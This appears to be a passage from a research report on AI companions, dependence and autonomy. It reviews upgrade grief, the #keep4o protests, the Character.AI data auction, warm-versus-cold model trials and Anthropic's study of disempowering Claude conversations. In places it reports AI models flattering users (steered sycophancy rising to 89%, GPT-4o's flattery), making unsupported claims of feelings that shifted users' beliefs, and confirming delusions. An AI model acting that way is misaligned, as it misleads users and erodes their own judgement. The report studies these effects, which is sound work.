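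The last experiment, with 302 users, found that an upgrade can feel like a loss if it alters the relationship. A companion that understood language better produced slightly more mourning than an unchanged one, with scores of 21 and 14. A companion that had become able to love 600 other users at the same time scored 40, although people agreed that it was technically more capable.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

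OpenAI considered its own change an upgrade. In the first week of August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model in February, and the protests resumed.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers all 1,482 public English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, excluding advertisements and duplicates. Two researchers read the posts, agreed on ten themes and marked each post for every theme it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. Most posts, 59%, fitted none of the themes.

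The practical complaints came from people who had spent months learning the model's quirks and had built their work around it. One called it a partner in a creative business and said losing it was a blow to that business. Other users were attached to the chatbot itself. One, who called it Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," so for this user Rui could not move to another model, even within ChatGPT.

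When a companion app called Soulmate shut down, the communication researcher Jaime Banks found that some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while those who thought of it as inseparable from the app grieved as if it had died. Lai, who recounts Banks's study, found few #keep4o posts about moving to another service. Most users there treated GPT-4o as irreplaceable, so protest was their remaining option.

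Among the campaigners' reasons, attachment was about twice as common as practical need. The figures do not measure how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each, and the hashtag was itself a demand, so people who preferred GPT-5 or had not noticed the change had no reason to use it.

Many campaigners also objected to having no say. Using lists of key words, Lai found that 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. The posts about choice were not reliably more likely to use the language of grief. Some of the link with rights is to be expected, since choice and rights are related subjects. Still, having no say seems to have been a grievance in its own right, which users could share even if they felt no affection for the model.

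Users reacted more mildly to GPT-4o's removal than to Replika's change. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a later version of the Replika research that compares the two reactions. Posts about Replika contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of total loss. ChatGPT users also ranked their assistant below every human relationship they were asked about. But users of either product who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to express poor mental health and to long for the old version.

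### Testing whether the later models had less empathy

Many of those who protested in 2026 said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, each with ten messages from a user in emotional difficulty, such as a recent bereavement or a romantic attachment to the chatbot. Keeman and Keeman sent the same messages to GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, five times each. Another AI system scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures.

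Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be due to chance. The models differed more in how they handled risk. Scores for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a scenario where a 17-year-old discloses a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score dropped to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But the newer models were more likely to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should be left to a professional, and scores for safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

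This is useful evidence against the claim that the newer models had become worse at acknowledging feelings, but it doesn't settle what users had lost. All three models scored so near the top of the scale that the AI judge's ratings could show little difference between them. The first author's company built that judge, and no human rated the replies for comparison. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the main GPT-5, so many paying users were probably comparing GPT-4o with a larger model. And the test conversations started without the months of shared history that the protesters had.

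Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was more erratic, and that people remember its occasional brilliant replies and forget the mediocre ones. The data support this only weakly. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied most, and nobody campaigned to save it. They reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation. The Replika experiments suggest a simpler possible explanation, that a new model can be as empathetic as the old one and still strike users as someone else. Users may also have missed GPT-4o's habit of flattering them, which a measure of empathy might not detect.

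### Character.AI goes to auction

Character.AI let users create characters with their own personalities and publish them for others to talk to. In 2025, under pressure over child safety, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with these characters, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Some teenagers had therefore lost their companions well before the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows.

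The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required disclosure before the bid could open the auction. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

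Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business on 1 December. Bidding opened at $10 million, and the winning offer was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer gets the brand, the website and apps, the AI models and the users' accounts. Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. Disney's purchase does not include the app or anyone's chat history. Both sales still needed approval from the bankruptcy court, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

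The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that adult users' accounts, characters and conversations would pass to the new owner so that people could continue without interruption. It would not transfer under-18s' accounts or data, and did not say in the announcement what would happen to those records. Children who gave a false age when they signed up may well be treated as adults in the transfer.

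Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia had gone to court in late November to oppose the terms of sale proposed at the time. The sale would have covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out the objections. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete a user's data on request, and it could have resold the conversations. Character.AI had told users in that policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and doctors. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*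 that the sale would also have included the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

The states asked the court to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Excluding the accounts of under-18s meets much of the request about children's chats. Character.AI responded to the concern about other data by saying that it was selling a working platform rather than a store of data, and that the new owner was committed to its privacy standards. That commitment was made in a press release, which is weaker than a contract term, and the states still wanted the buyer to be legally bound by the original promises.

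### Whether grief shows dependence

Users who grieve for a companion meet the definition of dependence used here, but their grief does not show that the companion was bad for them. Rita Leggett also met the definition, and her implant had done her good. Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their Replika, and grief for a pet is not evidence that the pet harmed its owner.

De Freitas describes companions as objects of attachment, in the sense psychologists first applied to an infant's bond with a parent. People with such a bond try to stay close to the other party, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to explore and act on their own. He finds some evidence of all four signs among companion users. He thinks companions attract strong attachment because they answer back, seem to understand, rarely judge and are always available, a combination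 that no pet or celebrity offers.

Grief is the second of these signs. The fourth, where the bond gives someone the confidence to act on her own, matters more for autonomy because it increases her independence. De Freitas says the evidence for this sign is the most tentative. He argues that attachment to a companion can be good for people and that unreliable support tends to make it anxious. Abrupt updates are one source of unreliability. If he is right, the company may have caused some of the clinging that observers blame on the user or the companion.

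The samples also leave out people who deleted the app without complaint. The Replika posts stop at the end of February 2023, less than four weeks after the change, so they cannot show who recovered. To find out whether a companion had left people less able to cope, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they started using it until well after they lost it, and compare them with similar people who never had one. The studies of Replika and GPT-4o did not do this. They establish that some users grieve, sometimes severely, when a companion changes, but it would take trials and long-term studies to find out whether those users were better or worse off for having had it.

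### A bond that a third party can alter or sell

In all three cases, a company could change or sell a user's companion without asking the user. This conclusion is firmer because it doesn't depend on how many people grieved or whether the companion was good for them. Luka removed the feature for users in countries where no regulator had ordered anything. OpenAI withdrew a model that paying customers had chosen over the alternatives. Character.AI put its users' characters up for sale along with its server contracts.

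Human friends also change and leave, but a friend who turns cold usually has her own reasons, and one can ask her about them. When Replika companions began refusing to flirt, they had no reasons of their own to give, because Luka had made the decision. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the risk of being discontinued among the traits that could reduce users' autonomy, though it presents the link as a hypothesis to test. It also points out that these relationships have no natural end. Many will therefore last until the user loses interest or the company withdraws the product.

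The effect on a person's judgement is easiest to see when she uses the companion for advice. Over several months she may learn, for example, that it is cautious about medicines and too encouraging about business ideas, and allow for both. When the company replaces the model, what she has learned may no longer apply. Keeman and Keeman measured a shift towards spotting crises sooner and advising more freely. A change like that would matter to her, but she could easily miss it if the name and the screen looked the same.

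Users could reasonably expect a warning, an explanation of what will change, and some time with the old version where it is safe. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed how these relationships end, and that users get no closure when they do. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the option of going back reduced mourning but did not eliminate it, so avoiding needless changes of personality would help more. Giving users a veto would not be a good remedy. Italy's regulator was trying to protect children, and a model that overlooks a teenager's self-harm should not stay in service because other people are fond of it. A company that loses millions of dollars a month also cannot promise to run anything forever.

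Even with warning, a sale can force users to choose between their privacy and their companion. The record of a user's conversations lets her companion pick up where they left off, and it is also a large part of the platform's value to a buyer. An adult user of Character.AI who doesn't want an investment firm to have her conversations could presumably delete her account before the sale closes, but she would lose her companion too. The court could make that choice easier by holding the new owner to the old privacy promises, as the states have asked.

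## Trials and long-term studies of AI companionship

A randomised trial can give better evidence than users' grief about whether a companion is good for them, because it assigns people to conditions by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the condition rather than from the kind of person who seeks out a companion. Researchers have run several such trials, most lasting a month or less. They have also followed some companion users for a year without assigning them to conditions.

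### Making one model warmer or colder

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran the largest trials. In 2025 Kirk and colleagues had 3,534 UK adults talk to versions of a single language model that were relationship-seeking to different degrees. They called a model relationship-seeking if it showed personality and humour, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences, gradually revealed more about itself and took an interest in the user.

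Kirk and colleagues produced such a model with a steering vector rather than a written instruction to be friendly, because a user who asked the model to act more like a tool might undo the instruction. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as its input. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, and used them to train the steering vector, another list of numbers. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

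The trials set the dose by multiplying the vector by one of five numbers, +1 (the warmest), +0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 (the coldest). At 0, the model behaves as released. In simulated conversations where the user demanded a different style, the steered model's score shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only verbal instructions shifted by about four points. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence.

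The vector that made the model more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. In the researchers' tests, the sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the vector's strength increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trials used. The trials therefore cannot fully separate the effects of relationship-seeking from those of sycophancy.

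Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 people in a four-week trial of weekday chats lasting five to ten minutes, and about nine in ten finished. Participants were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal or political) and a model with or without memory. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are weaker evidence than comparisons within either trial.

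### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from rising ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by only about three points over the month, so people grew somewhat used to them but did not come to dislike them. Participants found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

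Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models, and rose by about 2 points a week in every condition, slightly faster with those models. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking model also had a stronger wish for future AI companionship, again by about 6 points. A single session with a relationship-seeking model had no such effect a month later.

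Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of wanting from liking, the pattern that addiction research has linked to dependence. Participants in the trial felt less connected and less understood as the weeks went by, and this decline was fastest with the warm models. The decline weighs against an innocent explanation the researchers consider, that excitement was fading as it does in a good marriage, where the bond deepens and the partners come to understand each other better.

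The results fit the theory, but the measures of wanting are indirect. Participants were paid to talk to the model on a fixed schedule, so they could not show that they wanted it more by using it more often. The study instead relied on sadness at the end of a chat and stated interest in future companions. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. This may reflect attachment, or partly regret that a pleasant paid routine was ending.

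In the study's one test of behaviour, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but participants were not randomly assigned to these two conditions. Averaged over the doses, people said goodbye to warm models no more often than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

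Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual trends, because averages can hide people who react more strongly. Wanting and liking rose together for 45% of participants, while 23% became sadder at parting as they liked the model less. The researchers estimated that one more person would show this second pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. For people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations, the condition closest to real companionship, the estimate was one more in every 11. They call this figure the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology, but they did not show that these people were harmed. Each person's trend in wanting is also based on only four weekly answers.

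Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about +0.3, not far below the peak.

Developers commonly train models on people's preferences in short, separate conversations, where a warm model has its greatest advantage. This training would tend to move a model towards the level of warmth that produces the most attachment, even if the company did not mean to make anyone dependent. Preferences collected after a month of use would favour warmth much less.

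### Health, memory and beliefs about the machine

People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage faded over the weeks. Warmth did not lead to better health on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and social contact, which participants completed before and after the month. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health.

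The trial was large enough to make it unlikely that the effects of warm and cold chatbots differ by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A difference of that size would move an average person past about four in every hundred others. The trial shows that a month with a warm chatbot is about as good for people as a month with a cold one. Because everyone in the trial used AI, it does not establish what would have happened without AI.

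The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings for a month ended with worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They found these talks more engaging at first, but the difference wore off. They also scored almost 9 points higher on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using information from it. This is the trial's closest measure of the effect on a person's own judgement, but the trial did not assess whether the advice was good, and someone who follows sound advice may be judging well.

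Giving the model a memory had surprisingly little effect. The version with memory received written summaries of earlier chats, and participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without. But memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the model or on their health. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, and slightly more conscious, by 4.5. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm version thought it was considerably more personalised than those with a cold one did.

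In this trial, the model's manner contributed far more to the bond than its knowledge of the user did. This is some evidence against the assumption that a system must know a person well before she becomes attached to it. But a month of ten-minute chats leaves a model with little to remember, and memory may matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for two years.

After a month with a relationship-seeking model, participants were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, although most still thought they are not. A single session did not have this effect. Every participant had talked to the same underlying model, and those with the relationship-seeking versions had no better evidence about its inner life, only its descriptions of experiences and emotions that they could not check. Nobody set out to deceive them about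 consciousness, but their beliefs changed because of the model's tone and unsupported claims more than because of evidence.

### Two trials that found little overall effect

Companies also choose whether a chatbot has a voice and how expressive that voice is. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 people. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

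Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, were also more dependent on it.

The trial cannot show that heavy use caused the harm, because it randomly assigned the voice each participant heard but let participants choose how long to talk to it. Someone going through a divorce that month might have felt lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot had no effect on their mood. Testing heavy use itself would have required randomly assigning some people to long sessions and others to short ones. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

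In a smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or, as a control, play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or their relationships. But with fewer than about a hundred people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those Kirk and colleagues ruled out.

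Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company or support at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their dealings with friends and family. The impact measure was self-reported and counted both helpful and harmful effects, so a high score does not mean that anyone was worse off. The link is also only a correlation, even though the data come from a trial, because participants were not assigned to see Replika as humanlike.

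When the researchers followed up four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, as De Freitas notes in his review. This tempers the results on wanting, because it concerns what people did once nobody was paying them. It is still compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding that some people felt sad to lose a chatbot, since people can feel sad about losing something without trying to get it back. However, neither group of participants had gone looking for a companion, and people who do may form stronger habits.

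### Relief that lasts an afternoon

Unlike the trials with null results, some experiments found that companions eased loneliness. In the best known, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell by about 7 points after talking to the chatbot, from 34 to 27, and by about the same amount after talking to a person. Doing nothing made people lonelier, and YouTube made no significant difference. The chatbot's effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is large compared with most of the effects in the month-long trials.

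The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the group that talked to a person. About half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, although the results held when the researchers included most of them. The human partner was a stranger from the same online job site, which is a modest standard for judging a companion. People expected less relief from the chatbot than they got, which suggests that expectations alone did not produce the effect.

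A further experiment had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week, and their loneliness fell each time. A later version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes these in its abstract as "momentary reductions" after use. That description largely reconciles the experiments with the trials, since Kirk and colleagues also found that people's mood improved after a chat but that no benefit had accumulated by the end of the month. A companion may relieve loneliness only briefly, so that the person needs to talk to it again the next day.

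Talking to people may reduce loneliness more over time than talking to a chatbot. At the University of British Columbia, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned some first-year students to chat daily on Discord with Sam, a chatbot built to be an ideal supportive friend, and others to text a randomly chosen fellow student. Only texting with a fellow student reduced loneliness over time, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Li had expected the two to work about equally well. One possible reason for the difference is that a fellow student can become a friend outside the app. First-year students are unusually well placed to make friends, so the result may not apply to someone who is housebound.

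A survey of 467 people who already use AI socially suggests that feeling cared for and being less lonely are partly separate. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted these users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for, but loneliness was only weakly related to the type of bond. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show what the AI had changed. Its results do fit the idea that a companion can meet a need for warmth in the moment without reducing a person's wider isolation.

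### Two weeks without an assistant

The experiments so far gave people AI, whereas Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the others for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device.

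Participants who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people face to face. Two weeks after the break ended, when they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change.

Most of these people were not looking for company. About 84% said they used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in their conversations. The likeliest explanation is that someone who cannot ask ChatGPT for a recipe, for example, may call her mother instead. Among those in the two-week group who described changes in their social lives, about 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 19% mentioned seeking more contact in general. This kind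 of loss of human contact requires only frequent use of AI and the habit of asking it small questions, not an emotional bond with it.

The study's design allows a causal reading of the loneliness result, but there are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The one-day group also had a higher drop-out rate (26% compared with 14%), perhaps because its members stood to earn a bonus of about $6 instead of $80. If those who dropped out of that group were mainly people with busy social lives, the remaining members would make it look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the drop-out and got similar results, but the adjustment could not correct for differences they did not measure.

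They also found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, while hours of daily use made no difference. Older habits may displace more human contact, which would help explain why trials that introduce people to a new chatbot for three or four weeks find so little effect.

Two weeks after the break, the group that had gone without AI for longer felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations in each case. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended, and the difference in autonomy was barely significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The questionnaire also measures only whether people feel they act by their own choice, which is narrower than being able to reason for themselves. The result is worth testing in larger trials that measure people's decisions as well as their feelings.

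The study included only users willing to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, so it left out the people whose dependence would be most worrying.

### Following companion users for a year

Longer studies have had to be observational. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Repeated surveys let researchers see whether changes in loneliness or in the use of AI for companionship tended to come first.

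Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier afterwards. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Together these results suggest a cycle in which loneliness leads people to use chatbots and chatbot use makes them lonelier, but each half of the cycle rests on a different measure. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

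Confiding in a chatbot may matter more for well-being than simply using one. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who used it mainly for companionship scored roughly half a standard deviation lower on well-being than the others. The gap was wider among those who confided more in the chatbot or used it more intensively.

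Among users as a whole, however, more intensive use went with higher well-being, whereas heavier users did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues adapted a scale written for Facebook, which covers how far an app is part of someone's life as well as how often they open it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people did well if they used the chatbots intensively and took pride in this or found it meaningful. Because the scale partly measures pride and meaning, contented users will tend to score higher on it.

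The finding about confiding in chatbots is unexpected because people who confide in others usually feel better. One possible explanation is that a chatbot has no life of its own to talk about in return and may respond badly to a serious confession. Another is that people in distress have more to confess. The study was a single survey, so it cannot show whether the confiding or the low spirits came first. Stanford HAI's headline says that companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users, and its article points to people with few friends. The paper shows that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but it gives no evidence that such use weakened or strengthened the usual link between having few friends and feeling worse.

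The same group's later study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship at the second survey, and confided in them more. Frequent contact may therefore precede the emotional bond, even in people who did not download the app for company.

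Chatbot use at the start of the year had no significant direct link with well-being at the end, only indirect ones. People who used the chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and those who used them more a year later spent less time with others in person and felt worse. These indirect links were tiny, about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so the order in which they changed is unknown. People who already had less company may have turned to the chatbots for that reason. The trial that took AI away found a change of the same kind, which makes social displacement a more convincing explanation, but the two studies concern different products and mostly different uses.

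About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI. Intensive use at the start predicted who would continue, but using it for companionship or confiding in it did not. Most of the original participants never answered the second survey, so this is weak evidence about users in general, though it does show that a good number of people can stop.

### Neither attachment nor addiction shown

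Psychologists define "attachment" and "addiction" more strictly than most people do when talking about chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues that checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against these stricter definitions. The reviewers looked for the same four signs of attachment as De Freitas, including feeling secure enough to explore. Their criteria for problematic use were loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm. The studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

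De Freitas found some evidence of all four signs, so the two reviews seem to disagree. This may be due as much to their standards of proof as to the evidence. Impram and colleagues wanted to see what researchers had measured before accepting a label, and a questionnaire on which users say they feel attached does not meet that standard. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week study of 149 people, did find that perceived attachment rose. Very few studies have tested whether users would also take more risks in life because they had a chatbot to return to.

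The 12 studies are not a complete set, because the reviewers had lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct part of it. A review of so few studies also cannot rule out attachment or addiction to AI. A second review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, likewise says the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder.

None of this rules out dependence in the wider sense used here, which describes the grieving Replika users. The pattern that Kirk and colleagues found in 23% of their participants may be an early stage of such dependence. It does not meet the clinical criteria, and it is unclear whether it meets the wider definition. Nobody checked whether these participants kept using AI companions or whether going without one caused them problems.

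### What a month cannot show

Trials of this size are too small to reliably detect rare harms. If a companion drove one user in 10,000 into a crisis, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely include no cases, while a product with 20 million users would produce 2,000. Participants in the Oxford trial had a button for reporting harm and used it only for technical problems. This is reassuring about ten supervised minutes a day, but it is little evidence about people who talk to a companion alone late into the night. The trials described here enrolled adults, so they don't show how companions affect children.

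A month is also a short time in which to observe the changes that matter most to a person's independence. Friendships lapse over years, and someone who stops practising difficult conversations may not notice that she has become worse at them until she needs to have one. In most of these trials, researchers chose the chatbot, whereas users outside trials pick or design their own and can keep adjusting it.

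Longer trials raise an ethical problem. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that participants may become attached to a chatbot that researchers pay for, and grieve when the study ends and they lose it. Trials that are better at detecting dependence may also cause more of it. Taking AI away from existing users avoids creating new attachments, but it would deliberately impose on devoted companion users the loss that Replika users went through. A fairer version might pay volunteers to cut down gradually and let them go back whenever they liked, though the result would be less clear-cut.

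A team at Carnegie Mellon University is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm, because outsiders rarely see private chats. It is also simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). Court cases show how the worst outcomes developed but not how common they are. Simulations can show how a chatbot behaves after many conversations, but they can't show whether real users lose touch with their friends.

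*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) treats the overall effect of companions on people as an open empirical question. The report has co-authors from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, and it grew out of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic and several other AI companies attended. It calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". This fits the finding that most people who seek company from AI get it from a general assistant, so a study of companion apps alone would miss most of these people.

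Workshop participants could not agree on how much emotional intimacy an AI companion should be allowed to foster, or when protecting adults becomes paternalistic. The trials do not settle the dispute, since they found small average effects and a minority of users who may react differently. The report recommends that companies work more closely with academic researchers, who are more independent but lack the companies' records of how millions of people's use has changed over months and years.

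## What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show about handing over judgement

A company's own records can show events too rare to detect in a trial of 2,000 people. In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They examined how often people let Claude make judgements for them, for example by asking it whether a partner is "toxic" or by sending a breakup message it wrote.

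### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation with an AI is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest.

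A chatbot might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts but be swayed, without noticing, by pressure to put economic needs ahead of the environment. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but run short of time and ask an AI to draft her public comment, which then misstates her position. The definition is neutral about whether the forest should be protected, so a chatbot that pressed environmental objections on someone who cared more about new jobs would also disempower that person.

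The researchers define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, and they hold that each person must discover her own. An AI could therefore disempower someone even by replacing her values with better ones. This standard is hard to apply because people also change their minds in conversation for good reasons, and an observer may be unable to tell such a change from a distortion of their values.

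Deference counts as disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that the person would disown. Children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, often sensibly. The researchers treat loss of skill in the same way. Someone who owns a GPS receiver is no less empowered for having forgotten how to navigate by the stars. She would be less empowered if she lost a skill that she needed to see the world accurately or to act on her values, such as telling when a friend is lying.

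The Claude study defines situational disempowerment by what happens to a person, whereas this report uses "autonomy" to mean an ability. Someone who accepted every answer from a reliable AI might have accurate beliefs and act on her own values while doing almost no reasoning herself. She would not be situationally disempowered, but she might be losing autonomy, which the study was not designed to detect.

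### How one AI model rated another's conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to read the 1.5 million transcripts, and saw only ratings and summaries of groups of similar conversations. First, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests to fix computer code. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims, since Claude should not help such users act on their values. About 110,000 conversations, or 7%, remained.

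A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a mild case for beliefs, Claude might let a wrong statistic pass, while in a severe case it might confirm a delusion. For actions, the scale ran from a user asking "should I send this now?" to a user handing over many decisions in several areas of life.

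Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", which do not disempower anyone by themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. They were vulnerability (such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis), emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. Some users addressed Claude as "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions.

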